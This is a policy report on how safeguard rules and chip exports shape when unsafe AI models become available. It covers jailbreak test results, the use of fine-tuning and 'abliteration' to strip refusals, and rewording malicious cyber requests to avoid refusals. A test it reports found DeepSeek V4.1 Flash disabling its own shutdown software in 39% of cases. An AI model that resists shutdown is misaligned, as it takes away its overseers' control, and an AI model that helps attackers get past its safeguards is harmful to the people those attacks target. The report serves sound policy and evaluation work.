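# Safeguard requirements for AI developers in the United States and China, and how chip exports affect the speed at which unsafe models are built

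## Models, safeguards and chips: what a reader needs to know first

AI developers in the United States and China build models that write software, look for flaws in it and answer advanced questions in biology. Most of this is useful, but some of it would also help a person break into computer networks at scale or make a biological weapon. How soon someone with harmful aims can use such a model depends on when a developer first builds one and how long the developer's safeguards then prevent misuse. Governments influence the pace of development through the supply of computer chips, and the safeguards through the requirements they place on developers.

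A *dangerous capability* is an ability that would materially help someone cause mass harm. *Safeguards* are measures that stop people from using a model for serious harm, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, customer checks and protection of the model's files. An *unsafe model* has a dangerous capability but lacks adequate safeguards against its misuse. A very capable model is unsafe if a determined amateur can get around its filters. A weak model with no protections doesn't meet the definition because it would give an attacker little help.

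### Training and running a model

A model is stored as a file of numbers called *weights*, or parameters, and some models have more than a trillion of them. Training is the search for good values. The developer's software feeds in a passage of text, predicts the next word fragment, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds use worked examples and scored tasks to turn the predictor into an assistant or a programming agent. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to compute an answer without changing them.

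Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip first used for video games, suits this work better than an ordinary processor. The multiplication breaks up into many small calculations that do not depend on one another, and a GPU does many of them at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2017 NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the GPU market, added circuits that each multiplied two four-by-four grids, which takes 64 multiplications, in a single tick of the chip's clock.

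*Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run models. People count it in arithmetic operations or in chips. A common unit is the "H100 equivalent", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022.

Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than one chip can supply, so developers link chips by the hundred thousand. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train on a large cluster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of about 370,000 H100 chips. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 1,300 years for one run. The computing power of the largest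 AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with about 760,000 H100 equivalents. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, had about 130,000 in January. Allen, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the US Senate that a leading chip costs $25,000 to $60,000, so the chips alone for a leading site cost tens of billions of dollars.

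Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, and developers seldom disclose such figures. If other developers divide their compute similarly, a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run as well as how large their biggest models can be.

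Running a model strains a chip differently. The chip first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one fragment at a time, fetching weights from memory again for each fragment, so the usual limit is how fast data moves on and off the chip (its memory bandwidth) rather than how fast the chip multiplies. Some models are also too large for one chip. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has a trillion parameters. Stored at eight bits each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's newest chip holds 288, so just loading the model takes four chips. A company with millions of customers needs many more.

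### The chips, in order of power

Four NVIDIA products come up often in the dispute over sales to China. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. NVIDIA designed the H20 as a downgraded version to fit within American export limits. The H200, from 2024, is the best Hopper chip, an H100 with more and faster memory. Blackwell followed, and then Rubin, which NVIDIA reported in November 2026 had begun to ship. The speeds below are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a common format for training. The first three come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, and the last comes from NVIDIA's specifications.

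| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Compared with the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 1 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 6.7 times |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | about 5,000 | 17 times |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 59 times |

The ranking depends somewhat on the job. A Rubin is about nine times as fast as an H200 at arithmetic, but has only about four times the memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's best chips doubled every 1.4 years on 16-bit numbers, while bandwidth took more than three years to double. The H20 also compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. It is a poor chip for training, but IFP rates it as highly competitive on cost for some kinds of inference. Blackwell and Rubin chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster still, and Hopper chips cannot. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading model whose training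 had used 4-bit numbers to gain speed, but if developers learn to do this, the newer chips' advantage will grow.

Slower chips are also useful for training. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, describes training as joining enormous numbers of chips and using them together for a long time, so their total computing power is what counts. Nine H200s do roughly as much arithmetic as one Rubin. IFP estimated that a Chinese developer could build a training cluster from H200s that matches an American cluster of Blackwells for about 50% more money. The number of chips a country receives therefore matters as much as the chip model.

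### How safeguards work on a model that stays with its developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve their best models over the internet. Customers send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. Such models are called *closed*, and this arrangement gives the developer several points at which to stop misuse.

Developers can build two safeguards into a model's weights before release. First, they can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, which used less than 1% of the model's training compute but also removed many harmless documents. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests.

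The remaining layers sit around the model. A developer can check who a customer is before opening an account or unlocking sensitive functions. A separate program reads each request and can block it. If the model answers, another filter reads the answer before the customer sees it. The developer can also monitor accounts over time to catch misuse that no single request reveals, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces. If something still gets through, the developer can update the filters, cut off access, or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI used this kind of control in April 2025, when it went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

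All of this depends on nobody stealing the weights. A thief who copies the weights file gets the model without any of the outer layers, so protecting that file is also a safeguard.

Developers use several layers of safeguards because any single layer can fail. Even so, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past the combined safeguards about half the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

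### What a download removes

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the model, hospitals and companies run it without sending their data to anyone, and speakers of smaller languages adapt it.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the protection just described. The filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. The developer can't check who is using the model or see the requests and answers. It also can't recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, all existing copies would still work.

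The remaining safeguards are built into the weights. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, can remove trained refusals, and people have already used it to disable the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models. Only one person needs to do this for a given model, because the altered copy can then be shared like the original. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is harder to undo, at least when developers filter out a whole scientific field. But Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them laborious.

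Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their view is notable because the framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights. They point to one remaining obstacle, which is that the largest models need substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from attackers with resources. It is debatable how much protection this gives, because a criminal group or a state agency can rent chips, and a lone amateur may only need to find a copy that somebody else has altered and put online.

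Most leading American models are closed, while most leading Chinese models are open-weight. There are exceptions, such as the American open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and Z.AI all regularly publish their weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as its test case because it was the most capable open model. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, so the models just behind the frontier are mostly open-weight, and nobody can filter their use or recall them.

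### Misuse and loss of control

Fears about AI danger include two different risks. *Misuse* occurs when a person wants to do harm and the model helps. *Loss of control* occurs when the model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats these risks separately. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the report gives malicious use its own category and places loss of control under malfunctions.

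The main concern here is misuse rather than loss of control. The distinction matters because customer checks and request filters work against people who misuse a model, but do little about a model that misbehaves inside its developer's offices before any customer has used it. Publishing a model's weights also affects the two risks differently. Tse and colleagues think the evidence is clear that open release makes misuse worse, but they leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it.

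### Two levers on the date

The opening question can now take the form of a small calculation. For each model *i*, let *C* be the month in which it gains a dangerous capability, and *W* the number of months until a person with harmful aims can use it without adequate safeguards. The date is the earliest of the sums:

*D* = min (*C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer finishes such a model in January and keeps it closed, and that its safeguards hold for eighteen months. If a Chinese developer reaches the same capability in July and publishes the weights at once, the capability is available without safeguards from July, even though the American model's safeguards still hold.

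A *safeguard obligation* is a developer's legal duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to apply safeguards, before or after release. It affects *W*. If the Chinese developer in the example had to test first, and then serve the model only from its own machines until the model had safeguards that survive tampering, the date would no longer be July. For open-weight models, the duty has to apply before publication. Official bodies in Britain and the United States have named restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available for frontier models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

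Chip supply affects *C*. American export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and waits longer for each large training run. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but was the bans on chip shipments, a remark Allen quoted to the Senate. If a chip shortage delayed the Chinese model in the example from July to October, the date would also move to October, unless American safeguards failed sooner. If they failed in March, the date would be March, however few chips reached China.

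## Why safeguards in one country leave misuse possible

If one AI model refuses a request, the user can try another. This *substitution* is the main reason why safeguards in a single country protect people only for a while. A criminal who wants help breaking into a company's network will ignore models that aren't capable enough, however lax their safeguards, and pick whichever of the rest is most likely to comply. If an American model refuses and an equally capable Chinese model doesn't, the refusal only delays the criminal slightly.

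The mechanism fits in one line. Let *b*ᵢ be the share of harmful attempts that model *i* blocks, *c*ᵢ its level of ability, and *c* the level that the task requires. An attacker who chooses freely succeeds with probability

*P* = max (1 − *b*ᵢ), over all models with *c*ᵢ ≥ *c*

While only American models can do the task, the number of attackers who succeed depends on American block rates. Once a Chinese model reaches level *c*, it depends on the lowest block rate in either country, so strict American safeguards no longer protect the public if Chinese safeguards are lax. The formula is symmetric, so strict Chinese safeguards would not protect against a lax American model either.

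### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese models are equally capable, attackers make 1,000 harmful attempts, and each attacker picks whichever model is easier to misuse.

| American models block | Chinese models block | Successful attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 500 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 500 |
| 99% | 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 99% | 10 |

In the second row, American models let through a tenth as many misuse attempts as before, but the total number that succeed does not fall. Raising the share of attempts that Chinese models block from 50% to 99% cuts that number by a factor of 50.

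Some attackers will stay with the model they know or won't hear that another is laxer. If half of the 1,000 attempts are made on American models that block 99%, 5 of those 500 succeed, and 250 of the other 500 do. The total falls from 500 to 255, which is still about 25 times the 10 that would succeed if models in both countries blocked 99%.

The fifty-fold figure also assumes that each attacker tries only once. Someone with ten independent tries has about a 10% chance of getting through a filter that blocks 99% of attempts and is almost certain to get through one that blocks 50%, so the improvement shrinks to roughly ten-fold. A developer that closes suspicious accounts limits the number of tries and so gets more protection from the same filter.

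Lower prices also give attackers a reason to use Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The slightly older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

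### Why obligations must cover the decision to publish weights

If the Chinese developer in the last row of the table reaches a 99% block rate and then publishes the model's weights, that protection can be removed. Once someone shares a copy with the refusals stripped out, the block rate falls close to zero and nearly all of the 1,000 attempts get through. That is about twice as many as would get through with a model that blocks 50% of them but stays on its developer's servers.

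Anthropic's researchers tested "abliteration", a way of editing weights to suppress refusals, on GLM-5.3, the model that Z.ai released in August 2026. They found that they could weaken the model's refusals while it still performed most of its normal tasks, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

A law that only required developers to train refusals or reach some block rate would therefore miss the most important step, the release. Testing before release also has to use the model as attackers will have it, with its refusals removed. Testers don't routinely do this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, left each model's trained refusals in place when it examined GLM-5.2, so its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats the safeguard results as a lower bound on how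 easily people could misuse the model.

A developer that finds a dangerous capability before releasing a model's weights can keep the weights and serve the model from its own machines, publish a weaker model, or give defenders a head start and publish later. Z.ai chose a short delay. On 14 August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So a Chinese developer has already treated publication as a safety decision. But Z.ai set the length of the delay itself, and the tests that followed don't suggest that two weeks was enough.

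Restricting publication would take away the benefits of open weights described earlier. Anthropic, which criticised the release of GLM-5.3, acknowledged that the model could help people who defend computer systems. These are good reasons to apply the duty only to models with dangerous capabilities.

### How American and Chinese models compare in tests

CAISI's first comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Testers combined openly malicious requests with a common *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds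 NIST-Backed Study* reports ranges across public jailbreaks of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the worked example. If DeepSeek's model lets through 94% of attempts and the American models 8%, attackers who can choose any model will use DeepSeek's and succeed 940 times in 1,000. If DeepSeek had matched the American rate, they would have succeeded 80 times, about a twelfth as often. The calculation assumes that the models were equally capable, which they weren't. It also uses results from only one jailbreak, tested on models that are now more than a year old.

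Two later CAISI reports don't update the figure, since neither gives a rate for resistance to misuse. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found mixed results for the model's safeguards. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and sent them to each model with and without a jailbreak. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and counted the one that worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It did worse on sensitive biology questions, which it answered less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often and in more detail than the American models.

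CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent, building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) over as many as 300 messages, and it refused none of them. Most of its cyber refusals thus seem to depend on the request sounding criminal, so an attacker can avoid them by asking for the same technical work in neutral words. A regulator who tested only with openly malicious questions would have rated this model well.

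The comparison is not quite like for like, because CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without added filters. This is the right set-up for measuring the safeguards an attacker would face, since an attacker can download the Chinese models too. It is a weaker measure of how hard each developer tried to prevent misuse, because Z.ai's own online service may have filters that CAISI did not test.

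Later tests on newer Chinese models found even less resistance. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the week after its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Kimi K3 was much less dangerous than the best American models, though. On 41 tasks built from real flaws in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, with their filters switched off for the test, reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

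GLM-5.3 combined weak safeguards with much greater ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for controlled access, so their numbers deserve some caution. Irregular, an AI security firm, separately ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused no offensive task, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

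American safeguards have failed too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that somebody got past the cyber restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version of a more dangerous model, Mythos Preview. Given this failure and the earlier finding that skilled attackers can often beat layered safeguards, the 99% in the worked example is probably too high. Anthropic's own clean result against simple techniques is little evidence that its models would withstand patient attackers. A developer that has not released its model's weights can still repair the filters after such a failure.

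Evidence about Chinese models is also thin. A former State Department official complained in Just Security, a law and policy forum, that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from AISI, which had existed since 2023. Chinese developers disclose little themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and only nine of those 31 had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* pointed out.

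Chinese evaluators have begun to fill the gap, but so far they have mostly studied loss of control rather than misuse. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with core members from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 tests in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* says that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun mainly studied whether an agent stays within its instructions. In one test, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of cases, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. These results are useful evidence on loss of control and suggest that DeepSeek's safety training is improving, but they don't show how often the model would help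 a criminal.

### The time that Mythos gave defenders

If one country's safeguards hold only until the other country catches up, the value of those safeguards depends on what people do in the meantime. The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's testers worried most about a later step, Mythos's ability to turn separate flaws into attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

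Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos to the general public. It gave selected software companies and volunteer maintainers access through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues say participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

A temporary head start like this can do lasting good, because once a maintainer has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, attackers can no longer exploit it, even with a stronger model. But repairing flaws takes time after they are found. If maintainers could repair 1,500 flaws a month (an invented figure), then out of 10,000 flaws, 4,000 would still be open after four months and none after seven. A few extra months can therefore make a large difference, provided that defenders have access to the model and enough staff to act on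 what it finds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos in six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, released in August, did so on one important measure in about four months. In Anthropic's tests on the Chrome flaws, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees.

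Whether Chinese models have "matched" Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, depends on the skill. The ability to find flaws spread faster than the ability to exploit them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported in early July that GLM-5.2 already matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 far behind at building exploits, scoring 21 on the Chrome test against 57 for Mythos. Long attacks are harder still. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, whereas OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar set. Defenders may therefore have had only two or three months before attackers could cheaply search for the same flaws, and rather longer before an open model could carry out a whole operation alone.

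Some people doubt that Mythos needed such caution, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI discussed this objection in its review of the evidence. The objection counts against Mythos being uniquely dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about models without safeguards, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 closed and ran it behind filters. There may have been no catastrophe because the capability is less harmful than people feared, or because the filters prevented one.

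*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, suggests that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of the 41 Chrome tasks. That was a fair point in July, but GLM-5.3's 50 successes on the same set of flaws a month or two later weaken it. Even so, a browser flaw in a laboratory is easier to attack than a company with staff watching its network.

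AISI treats the delay before open models reach the cyber skills of closed ones as time to prepare. It measured this delay at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. If the delay keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time to prepare after each new closed model, and strict American safeguards won't lengthen that time.

### How competition weakens safeguards

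Substitution would be a problem even if each country set its safeguards independently, but each country's decision also depends on what it expects the other to do. A developer that spends a month on safety tests may worry that a rival will get ahead in that time, and a government may have the same worry about its whole industry. A simple game-theory model shows when this worry leads both sides to drop safeguards that both would prefer to keep.

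These numbers are also invented. If only one side drops its safeguards, it gains a lead worth 3 and the other side loses 3. If both drop them, neither gains a lead. If one or both sides drop them, each side loses 2 from misuse, because attackers everywhere can switch to an unguarded model. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China keeps safeguards | China drops them |
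|---|---|---|
| **US keeps safeguards** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **US drops them** | +1, −5 | −2, −2 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China keeps its safeguards, the United States gets +1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. If China drops its safeguards, the United States gets −2 by dropping its own and −5 by keeping them. China faces the same choice, so both countries drop their safeguards and get −2 each, although each would get 0 if both kept them.

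The result changes if the harm from misuse rises from 2 to 4. A side that drops its safeguards alone then gets −1, compared with 0 if it keeps them, so neither side wants to drop them first. But a side that expects the other to drop its safeguards still does better by following (−4 instead of −7). Suspicion is therefore enough to make both sides drop their safeguards, and credible reassurance is enough to prevent this. In general, a side gains by dropping safeguards against a rival that keeps them only if the lead is worth more than the harm, but against a rival that has dropped them it gains if the lead is worth anything at all, because the harm has already happened.

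When attackers need only one model with weak safeguards, they can substitute one country's model for the other's. After one country gives up its safeguards, the other country's safeguards therefore prevent very little misuse, and it has less reason to keep them. It would still have a strong reason to keep them if each unguarded model added its own separate harm.

A legal obligation changes these payoffs by making it expensive to drop safeguards. Suppose that each government imposes a penalty worth 4 on its own developers if they drop them, and take the developers as the players, with the lower harm of 2:

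| | Chinese developer keeps | Chinese developer drops |
|---|---|---|
| **US developer keeps** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| **US developer drops** | −3, −5 | −6, −6 |

Each developer now does better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other does. For this to hold, the penalty must exceed the value of the lead, which is 3 here. If only the United States passes such a law, its developer keeps its safeguards, the Chinese developer drops them and gets +1, and the American side gets −5, the worst result in the first table. Parallel obligations in both countries avoid that outcome. They don't strictly require a treaty, because each government punishes only its own companies.

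However, governments can repeal laws, and each government still faces the choice shown in the first table when it decides whether to pass or enforce one. Parallel obligations last only if each government can see that the other is enforcing its own, or if both come to believe that misuse will harm them more than a lead will help them.

### Does dropping safeguards win the race?

Fear of falling behind has already shaped policy. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with supporters warning that the country might otherwise lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. OpenAI and Google both stressed competition in their advice to the US government that year. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives these examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that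 a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would help either of them win. It would help only if it produced a lasting lead, if regulation slowed developers substantially, and if the extra speed made the country safer on balance. He argues that none of these conditions holds. In the payoff table's terms, he thinks the lead is worth much less than 3 and the harm is much more than 2.

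His main evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap did narrow, but a gap in general test scores is a poor guide to the gap in dangerous capabilities. In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by only 1.5 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions, yet scored less than half as high at building exploits. A lead of a few months can also still be useful. Glasswing's participants found their 10,000 flaws during such a lead. They could do so because Anthropic restricted access to its model, so the episode supports having both a lead and safeguards rather than trading one for the other.

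The claim that safeguards slow developers only slightly is harder to settle. Abiri says that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that uncertainty about liability can slow a firm more than a clear duty would. His wider evidence comes largely from environmental regulation, where a review of the research found generally small effects on competitiveness. Car makers and power stations are very different from AI developers, who may be only a few months apart. But the little evidence from AI also suggests that safeguards do not cause much delay. The filter for dangerous training data described earlier used less than 1% of a model's training compute, and Z.ai's extra safety work on GLM-5.3 took two weeks, both of which are small compared with a gap of several months.

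But the safeguards that would matter most for open-weight models are more of a burden to developers. Keeping the weights private takes hardly any research time, but it may lose a developer many customers, since many businesses choose Chinese models precisely because they can download and alter them cheaply. Anthropic also gave up general sales of Mythos Preview when it limited access. A Chinese developer could accept that testing is quick and still resist a rule against publishing weights because a rival would take its users. The argument that safeguards take little time doesn't help much here, and a rule that also binds rivals is more likely to work.

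Abiri's third argument is that deregulation makes a country less secure because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation now and for biological weapons later. Substitution supports his concern about the danger but limits what one country's rules can achieve. If capabilities cross borders within months, as he says, a country with strict rules for its own models will soon face the same tools from abroad, so his case against racing is strongest when both countries act on it. A country acting alone would get more lasting protection from the measures he lists that don't depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a dangerous order whichever country's model helped to write it.

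## What each country requires of its developers

Developers in both countries face binding rules, but the rules address different dangers. Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. China requires a company to register a model and pass a test before the public can use it, and most of the test concerns what the model writes about politics and society. The US federal government has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation, although in June 2026 it used export-control powers against Anthropic, which then withdrew two models worldwide.

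### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the only one of the three state laws in force by December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The full text of California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

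A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

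A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. For a small developer, this is little more than a product description. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

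California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. It doesn't require a model to pass an outside test or let any official stop a release. A company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another for real use.

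The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the game described earlier, a penalty changes a developer's choice only if it exceeds the value of getting ahead. A million dollars is unlikely to exceed that value for a leading model, unless the attorney general can count many violations. The publicity of a lawsuit, or the use of a broken promise as evidence in a private lawsuit, may deter developers more than the fine.

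### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escapes the control of its developer or user.

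This definition covers biological misuse well but cyber misuse only in part. A criminal who directs a model through a break-in, approving each step, is arguably supervising it, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. Most misuse of a model like Mythos Preview would probably involve a person in this way, at least for now. The act does not clearly require developers to cover such attacks in their frameworks, but they are free to do so, and the leading American developers do test for them.

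This act has a similar gap for stolen weights. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency or criminal group copied the weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty under this act to report the theft.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because the act's definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. An American developer that wants to publish a frontier model's weights must therefore issue a transparency report, as it would for any other deployment, and may then publish them.

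### Does the law reach Chinese models?

On paper, US state laws on frontier AI apply to Chinese developers, because they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). In practice, many Chinese models may be exempt because they were trained with so little computing power.

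A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each text fragment. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters on any one fragment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Such a model could still be good at finding software flaws, particularly if its developer used efficient methods or trained it on a stronger model's outputs. Training compute is easy to define in a statute, but it predicts danger less well as developers get more capability from each operation.

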